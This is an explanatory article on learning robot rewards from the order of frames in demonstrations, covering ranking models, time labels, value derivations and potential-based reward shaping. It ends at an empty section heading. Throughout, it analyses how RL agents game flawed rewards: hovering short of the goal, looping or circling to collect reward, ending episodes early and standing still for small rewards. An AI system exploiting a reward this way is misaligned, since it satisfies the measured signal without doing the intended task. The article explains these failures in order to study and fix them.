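# Learning Rewards from the Order of Frames in a Demonstration

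## How a video supplies its own ranking

Learning a reward from the order of frames is a robotics technique for getting a training signal from a recording of a task. The recording, or *demonstration*, is usually a video of a person or robot doing the task well, without the motor commands behind the movements. Researchers assume that later *frames*, or images in the video, show the task nearer to completion than earlier ones, and they train a neural network to reproduce that order. The network gives any new image a number, its *progress score*, and a robot learns by trial and error to reach states with high scores. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the area, from early work on demonstrations to systems that use large vision-language models to estimate how far a task has progressed.

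### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error part. Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning which actions to take in which situations to collect the most reward. At each time step, the learner observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The learner is never told the correct action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes the policy so that it earns more reward.

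The quantity to maximize is the *return*, the total reward from now on. In most versions a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive, and the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ and each $R$ is the reward at one later step. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it arrives at the next step, 0.39 if it is ten steps away and 0.14 if it is twenty steps away. The *value function* gives the return the learner can expect from each state if it follows its policy. A state that brings no reward can still have a high value because rewards usually follow it. Sutton and Barto draw this distinction between reward and value in their *Introduction*.

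### Why rewards for robots are hard to write

All of this assumes that the reward is given. In a video game the points can be the reward, but a robot in front of a drawer has no points, so somebody must write a program that computes a reward from camera images or sensor readings. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) note in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* that an engineer can hide a motion sensor in a door and compute the reward from its readings. Pouring a drink, they add, is much harder to measure, and the equipment needed to measure it would change how the scene looks to the robot's camera.

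The simplest option is to give a reward only for success. In an exercise in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe a robot in a maze that receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount, and is no better at escaping after a good deal of training. Slow and quick escapes both return exactly 1, so the robot has no reason to hurry. A penalty of −1 for every step, which the chapter mentions as a common choice, fixes this. But even with the penalty, all runs of the same length return the same total until the robot first escapes, so a run that ends one turn from the exit scores no higher than an equally long run spent circling the entrance.

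This problem is severe for robot arms because random movements almost never complete a task of several steps. Zhang and colleagues observe that a signal given only at the end does not show whether an action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work.

Rewarding intermediate steps fills the gap but carries a risk, which the same chapter of the textbook illustrates with chess. A program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. A progress score also rewards intermediate steps, and policies do learn to exploit it.

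### Inferring a reward from demonstrations and from comparisons

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from demonstrations and searches for a reward function that would make the demonstrator's behavior optimal or nearly so. Too many functions qualify. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. Practical methods add conditions that exclude such cases, but they still look for a reward that justifies the demonstrator's behavior, so a robot trained on clumsy demonstrations tends to be clumsy too. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) adds that such a reward may fit the expert's own path well but give no guidance elsewhere, where an untrained robot spends its time.

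Comparisons carry information that demonstrations alone lack. A person who could never write down a reward function can often pick the better of two attempts. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, converts such choices into scores. Every item has a score $u$, and the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

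The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If $u_i$ is 2 and $u_j$ is 1, the model predicts that the judge prefers $i$ with probability 0.73, and it predicts the same if the scores are 102 and 101. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of three gives 0.95.

In learning, the judge's choices are known and the scores are not, so a program adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, that penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose $i$ and 1.31 if the judge chose $j$. If a neural network computes the score $u$ from an image or a recording, it can also score items that no judge has compared.

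Brown and colleagues built a method called T-REX on this model. Their items were whole recordings of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and a recording's score was the sum of the rewards that a network assigned to its frames. A new agent trained on the learned reward beat the best ranked recording in seven of eight Atari games, scoring 221 points to 32 in Breakout. It scored zero in the eighth game, Hero. Two imitation methods they tested for comparison usually did worse than the average recording.

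Some theory supports the result. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that in some tasks a reward can make the expert's policy optimal yet give a mediocre policy and a dreadful one the same total. Ranking the three policies rules out that reward. They also calculate how quickly comparisons narrow down the possible rewards, assuming the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each comparison then cuts away some of the possible weights. If these cuts are random, four are enough to remove 90 percent of the ambiguity and seven to remove 99 percent. The researchers acknowledge that real comparisons are not random in this way, so the figures are best taken as a reason to expect that a modest number of varied comparisons can teach a lot.

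### Ten comparisons from five frames

A video of a task done well contains comparisons that nobody had to make. Take a clip of a hand opening a drawer, cut down to five frames. Under the assumption that later is better, each frame outranks all the frames before it:

| Frame | What it shows | Frames it outranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drawer shut, hand at a distance | none |
| 2 | Hand on the handle | 1 |
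| 3 | Drawer open by a finger's width | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Drawer half open | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | Drawer fully open | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Five frames give ten ordered pairs, and a clip of $n$ frames gives $n(n-1)/2$, so fifty frames give 1,225. The only label is each frame's position in the file. This ordering is the *temporal ranking* of the demonstration. In Rank2Reward, Yang and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry model to such pairs.

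In the drawer example, a network that has learned nothing gives all five frames the same score, so each of the ten pairs adds 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of 6.93. If training brings the scores to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the total falls to 1.75. If the network swaps the scores of the third and fourth frames, rating a barely open drawer above a half-open one, the total is 2.75. Training reduces the penalty, which pushes the network toward the correct order.

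Even in this small case, the ranking does not determine how much better one frame is than another. Scores of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 keep the same order and give an even lower loss. The ten pairs are also not ten separate pieces of evidence. Any scores that put each frame above the one just before it get all ten right, so four of the comparisons imply the other six. A longer clip of the same drawer would add many more pairs but much less new information about drawers.

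Other methods rank whole attempts. In one test, Brown and colleagues paid crowd workers to compare recordings, and the workers were 63 to 88 percent accurate. In another, they assumed that an agent's later training runs were better than its earlier ones. For a successor method, D-REX, Brown, Goo and Niekum copied the demonstrator's policy and ranked its runs lower the more random noise they added. According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), this rule may fail in more complex domains. Frame ranking orders the moments inside one good attempt, so it needs no judge and no bad attempts, but this also means the network's training includes no examples of failure.

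### From recognizing actions to rewarding them

Sorting frames came from computer vision, where it was used to recognize what people in a video were doing. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (2020) credits a method named VideoDarwin with starting this line of work, and Fernando, Gavves and colleagues describe it at length in *Rank Pooling for Action Recognition* (2015). People perform the same action at very different speeds, but its stages mostly keep the same order. For each video, the researchers therefore fitted a separate linear function that gives later frames higher scores. They discarded the scores and kept the function's weights, a list of numbers as long as the description of a single frame, as a summary of how the scene changes. A classifier trained on these summaries recognized actions 7 to 10 percentage points better than one trained on the average of the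 frames. The ordering step needed no labels and did not depend on the speed of the action.

When Fernando and colleagues described each frame independently, a frame's content was only weakly related to its time, and the fitted scores fluctuated. They got smoothly rising scores only after replacing each frame with the running average of all frames up to that point. That average contains the history of the video, but a robot's reward often has to come from the current camera image alone, which makes the ordering harder to learn.

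A robotic reward needs the opposite half of the method, the score, which must come from one function that works for every video of the task, including videos of future attempts. In 2016, Sermanet and colleagues, then at Google Brain, took a step in this direction, though they used a handful of ordered stages, whereas later methods would rank single frames. They had about a dozen phone videos for each of two tasks, opening a door and pouring a drink, with 30 to 50 frames per video. This was far too little data to train a vision system, so they used the internal activations of a network already trained to classify photographs, without retraining it.

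A program first cuts each video into a chosen number of consecutive segments, placing the cuts so that the frames within each segment are as similar as possible. A simple classifier for each segment then learns to recognize its frames from the borrowed measurements. The final reward is a weighted sum of the classifiers' outputs, leaving out the first segment because it shows only the starting position. To reflect the order in time, the weight doubles from each segment to the next, so with three segments the second counts for 2 and the third for 4.

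Sermanet and colleagues had people mark the true steps in test videos and measured their overlap with the classifiers, meaning the number of frames that both assigned to a step divided by the number that either did. For the door, the overlap was 75 percent with two steps and 54 percent with three, against 34 and 26 percent for random guessing. For pouring, it was 69 and 50 percent, against 31 and 25. The rewards also depended more on the scene than on elapsed time. On a test video that began with the pouring already complete, the reward was high from the start. But in another pouring video the reward stayed flat while the glass filled, probably because a clear liquid looks much like clear glass, and the classifier for the hand on the door handle was noisy.

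The robot experiment covered only the door. A robot arm started with rough movements that opened the door about one time in ten and improved them over eleven rounds of ten attempts each. With the learned reward, it reached a 100 percent success rate about as fast as with a reward from a sensor on the door, or faster. This held even when all the videos showed human hands and the network had never seen a robot arm. That is a strong result for eleven videos, but a robot that already succeeds once in ten tries would also have learned something from a bare success signal. The experiment therefore does not show whether such a reward can guide a robot that has never succeeded. The camera also stayed in one place. Sermanet's next method, time-contrastive networks, addressed changes of viewpoint and used the timing of frames to train the visual features themselves.

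## Why a later frame should be a better one

The conclusion that a later frame is a better one depends on four assumptions:

1. The demonstration succeeds.
2. The demonstrator is close to optimal, so no much faster route was available.
3. The task has an end state, and the whole aim is to reach it.
4. Each image shows enough to identify the state of the scene.

Papers often state the assumptions behind treating later frames as better in a single line. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses a progress score to find the weak stretches of robot recordings. It assumes that successful demonstrations are near-optimal and progress smoothly, so it gives frame $t$ of a video with $T$ steps the target $t/T$. A training target taken from a frame's position in its video is called a *time label*.

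### Counting the steps left

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, derive the link between time and value from a cost of 1 per step, like the penalty in the maze: the reward is −1 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0. They also assume deterministic transitions, which means that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The value of a state under the best policy, written $V^*$, then satisfies

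$$V^*(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_a V^*(f(s,a))$$

where $r(s)$ is the reward in state $s$ and $f(s,a)$ is the state to which action $a$ leads. One can solve this backward from the goal, which is worth 0. With no discount, a state one step before the goal is worth −1, a state two steps before it is worth −2, and so on. An optimal demonstrator takes the shortest route, so in a video that reaches the goal at frame $T$, frame $t$ has exactly $T-t$ steps left and a value of $-(T-t)$. The value rises by 1 with every frame.

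The argument depends on all of its assumptions. If the demonstrator wasted time, a good robot could finish from frame $t$ in fewer than $T-t$ steps. If actions had random results, the video would show only one lucky or unlucky run, and its length could differ from the average. The images must also reveal the state of the scene, because value depends on that state and the network receives only pixels.

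A different reward leads to the same order. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. With a discount $\gamma$, a state $n$ steps away is worth $\gamma^n$. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity as its label, with the decay factor written δ. Without a discount, as in the maze, every state would be worth 1, so the values could not rank them. A discounted step cost gives $-(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$, which is $\gamma^n$ scaled and shifted, so both rewards rank states in the same order.

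Here are the values for the five-frame drawer video, if one step separates neighboring frames:

| Frame | Steps left | Cost of 1 per step, no discount | Reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.9 | Reward of 1 per step, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 0.66 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

With the step cost, neighboring frames are always 1 apart. With the discounted goal reward, the gap between them grows from 0.07 at the start to 0.10 at the end. The derivation therefore determines the order of the frames, but their spacing depends on the starting reward.

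### A positive reward at every step

The last column of the table bears on how Yang and colleagues justify frame ranking in Rank2Reward. They assume that demonstrations are optimal and that optimal behavior makes steady progress toward the goal. They state this formally as Assumption 1, that the unknown true reward exceeds some positive constant in every state. They write that this suggests the value under an optimal policy rises on the way to the goal.

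The following check is not from the paper and needs only the definition of value. The value now equals the next reward plus γ times the value one step later. With no discount (γ = 1), the value one step later is the value now minus the reward just collected. If every reward is positive, the value falls at every step, as in the last column, because less reward remains to collect.

Discounting alone does not guarantee that later frames have higher value. Rearranging the same equation shows that value rises from one step to the next only when the reward at that step is less than $(1-\gamma)$ times the current value. Suppose γ = 0.9, the reward is 1 at every step, and reaching the goal gives a final bonus $B$. A state $n$ steps from the goal is then worth $10 + 0.9^n(B-10)$, which rises toward the goal only if $B$ is greater than 10. The positive reward at each step works against the rise, so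 the bonus must be large enough to outweigh it.

Assumption 1 guarantees only that the reward already collected keeps growing, which happens on any path, even one that circles the entrance of a maze. It therefore gives no reason to prefer later frames. This flaw in the formal statement leaves the method intact, because the informal premise of steady progress still implies that later frames are better, if progress means having fewer steps left. Either a step cost or a discounted goal reward justifies this inference.

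### Tasks that break an assumption

Some tasks have no end state, such as keeping a pole balanced upright on a cart. The demonstration ends because someone stopped recording, so "steps left" has no meaning, but the time labels still run from 0 to 1. If all the frames look alike, a network trained on those labels will predict roughly their average, 0.5, for every frame, which is useless but harmless. If the cart creeps to the right during the recording, or the daylight fades, the network can reduce its error by giving higher scores to frames where the cart is further right or the room is darker. In the first case, a robot trained on that score would earn reward for moving right. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their method to tasks that end in a desired state.

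Li and colleagues studied people who know what to do but have poor controls. A joystick may move a robot arm in only one plane at a time, so the operator has to switch modes and the arm moves in slow, separate segments. On a real arm, a policy that copied such demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object and place it, while a policy trained with their progress reward and free to find its own route took 12 seconds. Time labels from these videos measure how long the operator still needed, so they reflect the value of the operator's policy, not the best possible policy. If the operator first backs the arm away to line it up, the retreat gets a higher label even when a direct reach was possible.

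In some tasks, demonstrators have to explore before they reach the goal. Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, worked with people who slid an ultrasound probe over a soft container to find a hidden object. They assumed only that a later image is *more likely* to be better. Their Bradley–Terry model gives some probability to the earlier image being better, so it can tolerate temporary dips. They compared it with labels that rise linearly with time, in a simulated grid where each method learned from five demonstrations. When the demonstrators walked straight to the target, agents trained on ranked pairs collected an average reward of 9.51, and agents trained on linear labels collected 7.39. When the demonstrators had to explore first, the averages fell to 7.42 and 2.77. Results varied widely between trials,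 with standard deviations of 4 to 6, but the large drop for linear labels is hard to attribute to noise.

A later frame can be worse than an earlier one if the video includes a failed attempt. Suppose a robot picks up a cup, drops it, picks it up again and puts it on a shelf. The frame of the fallen cup comes after the frame of the cup in the gripper, so a reward learned from time labels would count the drop as progress. In *UR-VC*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found such setbacks in recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding clothes. In one, a grasp slips and wrinkles return while the time label $t/T$ keeps rising. To estimate progress without relying on the timing of a single recording, they found similar images in other recordings and averaged their time labels. By this estimate, progress fell over the next 1.7 seconds or so for 13.4 percent of frames. They had no true measure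 of progress to check this against, so the figure's accuracy depends on the image matching.

If a robot drops a cup and the recording ends there, the last frame still gets the highest label, so the network learns that a cup on the floor is the goal. Marking failures prevents this. OpenTau's *RECAP Training on pi0 policy*, a guide to training a robot's value function on both successes and failures, subtracts 1 for each remaining step, plus a constant if the attempt fails. If that constant is 100, a frame ten steps before a failure is worth −110, against −10 for a frame ten steps before a success. Within the failed recording, the value still climbs from −110 to −100. The network can learn that the later frames are worse, but only because frames like the earlier ones, with the cup still in hand, also appear in successful recordings.

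**Images that do not identify the state.** Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer, places an object inside and draws back. The same image appears twice, once with four steps left and once with one, so a network that sees single images can do no better than predict the average, 2.5. The true steps left in their six-image sequence are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the network would predict 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 0. The prediction rises from 2.5 to 3 just after the reach, so the hand appears to be further from finishing when it is closer.

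In *Rethink Before You Execute*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case. They started with a small network that learned time labels well on recordings of a robot taking drinks. They then followed each recording with a reversed copy, so that every image appeared twice, with two labels that added up to 1. The network's predictions became erratic and bore no relation to the labels. The network also received the step number, so it could have fitted the labels by counting steps. Because it didn't, Ye and colleagues infer that it had been judging progress from the scene. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one small network.

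Elapsed time is a more useful shortcut in other tasks. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) examines demonstrations in which a robot repeats a movement several times, so a single image may not show how many repetitions are complete. In one set of 90 demonstrations, a predictor given only the time step identified the correct number 92 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for always guessing the most common number. Time labels on such recordings could therefore teach a network with some memory to track elapsed time and ignore the repetitions. The paper's evidence that robots take this shortcut comes only from simulation.

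A jammed peg may belong in this group too. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes a robot that must pull a stuck peg partway out before trying again at a better angle. The learned score falls during the pull, which penalizes the right move. The paper attributes this to the assumption that progress never goes backward. But the pull is progress if we measure progress by the number of steps left, because it is the quickest way to finish. The problem is more likely that a half-inserted peg looks much the same whether it is stuck or sliding in, and the demonstrations mostly show it sliding in.

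### Within a video, between videos and beyond them

The derivation supports only the claim that later frames are better within a single video. It does not show that frames the same fraction of the way through two videos represent equal progress, or that a score learned on demonstrations correctly ranks states outside them.

The claim that later frames are better holds up fairly well. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, accept that achievement increases with time in successful demonstrations. Even in the clothes-folding recordings, the corrected progress labels of Zhao and colleagues had a correlation of 0.98 with $t/T$, partly because their method can never move a label by more than 0.3. There are still local errors. Liang and colleagues point out that a score trained on time can credit a robot for pulling back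 to regrasp an object whether or not the retreat helps.

Comparing fractions across different videos is much less reliable, because the derivation yields the number of steps left, which $t/T$ does not preserve. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) gives a clear example. A robot must leave a plush doll on its back in the middle of a table. This takes about 17 seconds if the doll already lies on its back and the robot only has to push it into place, and about 28 seconds if the robot must flip it first. A doll on its back and off center is labeled 0 at the start of a push-only video. In a video with a flip, the same state would come about 11 seconds in, if the push then takes as long as usual, and its label would be 0.39.

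For this task the researchers switched to the time remaining divided by the median demonstration length, about 25 seconds. *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (Lee, Szot and colleagues, 2021) also counts back from the goal. In its diagram, the final frame of every demonstration scores 1 and each earlier frame scores 0.1 less, so a five-frame demonstration starts at 0.6 and a three-frame one at 0.8.

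Counting back from the end removes the effect of different starting positions but not of different speeds. Two people who fold the same shirt at different speeds reach the same half-folded state with different amounts of time left. *SARM* (2025) reports that T-shirt folding demonstrations vary greatly in length and in their sequence of movements, so labels based on frame number do not line up between them. The mismatch also distorts the credit for single actions. Zhao and colleagues show that the change in $t/T$ over a fixed number of steps is the same everywhere in a video. Ten steps earn 0.1 in a video of 100 steps and 0.05 in one of 200, whether they smooth the cloth or wrinkle it. A network might then learn to recognize fast operators by incidental details of the scene. Ranking only pairs from the same video avoids directly comparing times across videos, though the network must still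 fit all the videos with one score.

The derivation supplies no labels for states outside the demonstrations. An *out-of-distribution state*, one unlike any in the score's training data, still has a true value, since the best policy would need some number of steps to finish the task from there. No video records that number, so the score depends on how the network extrapolates. Yang and colleagues warn that a ranking learned from expert videos alone gives no meaningful reward in such states and may rate them too highly. Lee and colleagues report the same inaccuracy, and they keep updating their score with the robot's own attempts, training it to score those attempts close to zero.

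Li and colleagues object that this also penalizes good discoveries. A robot that finds a shortcut the joystick operator could not take gets a low score for the states that make it faster. *Beyond Pixels* describes a similar problem for a robot that attaches four legs to a table. The legs can be attached in any order, but if every demonstration uses the same order, the learned score discourages the others.

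Errors also occur in the other direction. Liu and colleagues tested several scores on a simulated robot that made the motion of opening a window without touching the handle. Two of the earlier scores, including the frame ranking of Yang and colleagues, were too high because the motion looked like the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues chose the rollout as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

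## Rewarding a high score or a rise in the score

A progress score rates an image, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step. The simplest conversion is the *state reward*, which gives the robot the score of the state it has just reached. A *difference reward* is the change in the score from one step to the next. Engineers can also use the score as a weight instead of as a reward, so that a robot learning from recordings copies the good stretches more closely than the bad ones. These choices lead to different behavior even when the score is accurate.

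### Hovering just short of the goal

Suppose a robot is opening a drawer, and each step toward success raises the score by 0.1, from 0 at the start to 1.0 at success. An *episode*, or single attempt, ends at success or after 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted. One robot goes straight to the goal. Another opens the drawer until the score reaches 0.9 and holds it there until the episode ends.

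Under the state reward, the robot that finishes collects 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, for a total of 5.5. The hovering robot collects 4.5 as its score rises to 0.9, then 0.9 for each of the other 91 steps, for a total of 86.4. Under the difference reward, finishing earns 1.0 and hovering earns 0.9.

| What the robot does | Total state reward | Total difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 10 steps, which ends the episode | 5.5 | 1.0 |
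| Hovers at 0.9 until step 100 | 86.4 | 0.9 |
| Finishes in 10 steps, but the episode runs on to step 100 | 95.5 | 1.0 |

Under the state reward, a robot gets a higher return by hovering near success than by finishing, because the reward stops once it succeeds. Discounting does little to prevent this. A robot with a score of 0.9 can finish now for a return of 1.0, or wait one step and then finish for 0.9 + γ, so waiting gives the higher return whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.1. Liu and colleagues trained their agents with γ at 0.99.

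One fix is to let the episode continue after success, as in the last row, so that the reward stays at 1.0 per step while the drawer is open. Another is to add a bonus for success, which in this example must exceed 80.9. Liu and colleagues set their bonus at ten times the largest learned reward in the first 100 or so attempts. Here that rule would give at most 10 under a state reward, far too little. Under a difference reward it would give 1.0, which is more than enough, because finishing would then earn 2.0 and hovering only 0.9.

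Yang and colleagues defend rewards that rise along the optimal path, as a value function does, arguing that they can speed up learning and keep the resulting policy close to optimal. This makes sense for a robot that looks only a step or two ahead, since it will move to the highest score within reach. But in the drawer example, the robot would have to be very shortsighted for the argument to hold.

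The difference reward has weaknesses too. Its margin in the example is only 0.1, so if the network scores a fully open drawer at 0.85 by mistake, hovering again gets more reward. Like the reward of +1 for escaping the maze, it also doesn't reward speed unless there is a discount.

### The shaping theorem

If rises in the score are rewarded, falls must be penalized. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle on a short path, where each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If a designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal, riding one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the rider can repeat this forever. Subtracting 3 for each move away from the goal fixes the problem, since the round trip then earns −2. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded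 a learning agent for driving a bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles, 20 to 50 meters in radius, around its starting point.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of repair works in general. Let $R$ be the true reward and let Φ, the *potential*, be any function that assigns a number to each state. The shaped reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

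$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that the same policies are optimal under $R'$ and $R$, whatever effects actions have in the environment. This technique is called *potential-based reward shaping*, and a progress score can serve as the potential Φ.

The proof follows from adding up the extra rewards over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

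$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last terms remain. The policy can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because the starting state is set before the policy acts. If the attempt never ends, the last term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping then changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the same.

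*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that no other extra reward is safe in this way, even if the designer knows something about how the environment works, such as that a robot cannot jump between distant places. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown this for a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works. The newer result requires that, in some environment consistent with the designer's knowledge, the robot could choose between any two states that can follow the current one.

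When a progress score is used for shaping, the shaping term must use the same γ as the learner. If a designer leaves γ out and rewards the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the robot receives the shaping term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). With γ at 0.99, this extra term rewards a high score at one percent of full strength. Without a discount, every policy must eventually reach a final state. According to *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017), the potential may change during training under mild conditions, which is useful because some methods keep updating their score while the robot learns.

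Grześ shows that the potential must be zero wherever an attempt stops, including a stop caused by a time limit, and this is the condition that matters most here. He gives the example of a state from which an agent can go to either of two end states. The first gives a true reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second for any γ above 10/99. This does not contradict the theorem, because the $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ term no longer vanishes and depends on where the agent stops.

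### Shaping without a true reward

The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policy of the true reward. If the true reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, with or without shaping. In the drawer example, if the potential is zero when the episode ends, the robot that finishes collects 0.9 over nine steps and loses 0.9 on the tenth. The hovering robot loses its 0.9 when time runs out. Both total 0, and so does a robot that never moves.

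The difference reward therefore gives the totals of 1.0 and 0.9 in the table only because it breaks Grześ's condition and keeps the final score. Without a discount, the return is the last score minus the first, so the robot in effect gets a single reward for the last image of the attempt. Training then pushes it toward whichever reachable image the network scores highest, whether or not the drawer is open in it.

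Experiments fit this picture only in part. Liu and colleagues combined their learned reward with a success signal and got almost perfect results on nine of ten simulated tasks within 200,000 steps of practice. They report that agents trained without the success signal had no successes in the same number of steps, although they had begun to complete parts of the tasks. These agents might have succeeded with more practice. On a cube-pushing task in another simulator, Liu and colleagues report strong performance from the learned reward alone.

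*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) follows the theorem more closely. It adds the discounted change in a progress score to a real reward for completing the task, and it sets the potential to zero in final states. After 30 minutes of training on three precise insertion tasks, real robots succeeded 60.0 percent of the time, 36.7 percentage points more than robots that received only the completion reward. On three object-handling tasks, the success rate was 90.0 percent, a gain of 23.3 points. Shaping does not change the optimal policy, so these gains come from faster learning, which the theorem does not guarantee.

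How much shaping speeds up learning depends on the potential. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential is the optimal value function $V^*$. With this potential, the best action in each state is worth 0 after shaping and every other action is worth less, so the robot can choose the best action from the immediate reward alone. A good progress score is close to this ideal, at least along the demonstrated path, because it tracks the number of steps left. But Nie and colleagues warn that if a score trained on time labels rises during a setback, shaping rewards the actions that caused it. Such errors don't change the optimal policy, but they can slow learning, and a real robot has limited time to practice.

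### Rewards with a fixed sign

Some methods use the logarithm of a probability as a reward. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never above 0, and additional steps can't raise the total. If each drawer score is the probability, finishing in ten steps totals −7.9 and hovering until step 100 totals −17.5, so hovering no longer earns more than finishing. But if knocking the drawer off its rails also ends the episode, a robot that does this on its first step, with a score of 0.1, totals −2.3, a higher total than it gets for finishing the task.

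The penalty of −1 per step in the maze is harmless because escaping is the only way to end the episode. A robot arm can usually end an episode in other ways, such as dropping an object out of reach or triggering a safety stop. The frame-ranking part of Yang and colleagues' reward is a logarithm of this kind, though they add a second term that can be positive or negative.

Researchers in *adversarial imitation learning* met the same problem earlier. There, a network called a discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert rather than the learner, and the learner's reward is usually either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that positive rewards can lead an agent to loop instead of completing a task, even with a perfect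 discriminator. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the reward is 1 for each expert action and 0 for any other. An expert who finishes in ten steps gets a total discounted reward of about 9.6, while an agent that makes one expert move, undoes it and repeats this forever gets about 50.

Positive rewards are still useful where the aim is to keep going. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) observes that they work well in environments that pay a bonus for surviving each step, and that a reward with only negative values cannot learn such a bonus. It traces the bias to the algorithm implicitly assigning a reward of zero once an episode ends. A robot that otherwise receives positive rewards therefore has a reason to prolong the episode, while one that receives negative rewards has a reason to end it. The paper proposes learning a reward for the time after the end too. *Reward function shape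 exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that this turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires changes to the environment's software.

### Loops when the score compares two frames

If a network scores single images and the reward is the difference between two scores, a robot that returns to where it started earns no net reward, apart from the effects of discounting. The rises and falls in score cancel. Liu and colleagues instead train a network that takes in two frames and estimates the progress between them. These estimates need not sum to zero when the robot returns to its starting point.

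The following numbers are invented for illustration. A drawer can be shut, half open or fully open, and the robot can slam it shut between one frame and the next.

| Move | Estimate from two frames | Difference of single scores 0, 0.3 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut to half open | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Half open to fully open | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Fully open to shut | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Whole loop | +0.2 | 0 |

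The network correctly scores slamming the drawer as a setback, but it makes the penalty too small. In 99 steps the robot can go around the loop 33 times and collect 6.6, while opening the drawer once and leaving it open earns 0.6. If each frame had a single score, the values in the middle column would be impossible, because the first two moves would fix the third at −0.6.

Playing clips forward and backward may not reveal this flaw. Suppose the network also gives each reversed move the opposite reward, for example −0.3 from half open to shut. Going back and forth between any two states then earns 0. Jenner and colleagues describe a better test, the *curl*, which compares the rewards along a pair of two-step routes with the same start and end. Going from shut to half open to fully open earns 0.6. Opening the drawer in one move and then waiting a step earns 0.4, if waiting earns 0. The totals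 differ, so the reward cannot be a difference of potentials.

A robot can also collect reward by standing still. If the network returns 0.01 instead of 0 for two identical frames, a robot that does nothing for 100 steps receives a total reward of 1.0.

Liu and colleagues say that stalls, loops and regressions receive lower or even negative rewards. Their training encourages this by showing the network pairs of frames in both orders, but doesn't guarantee it. They tried three alternatives that scored each frame of an attempt and used the differences between scores as rewards, and all three performed worse than the two-frame network. On these simulated tasks, with a large bonus for success, the two-frame network's better estimates apparently mattered more than the protection against loops that score differences provide.

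### Weighting recorded attempts

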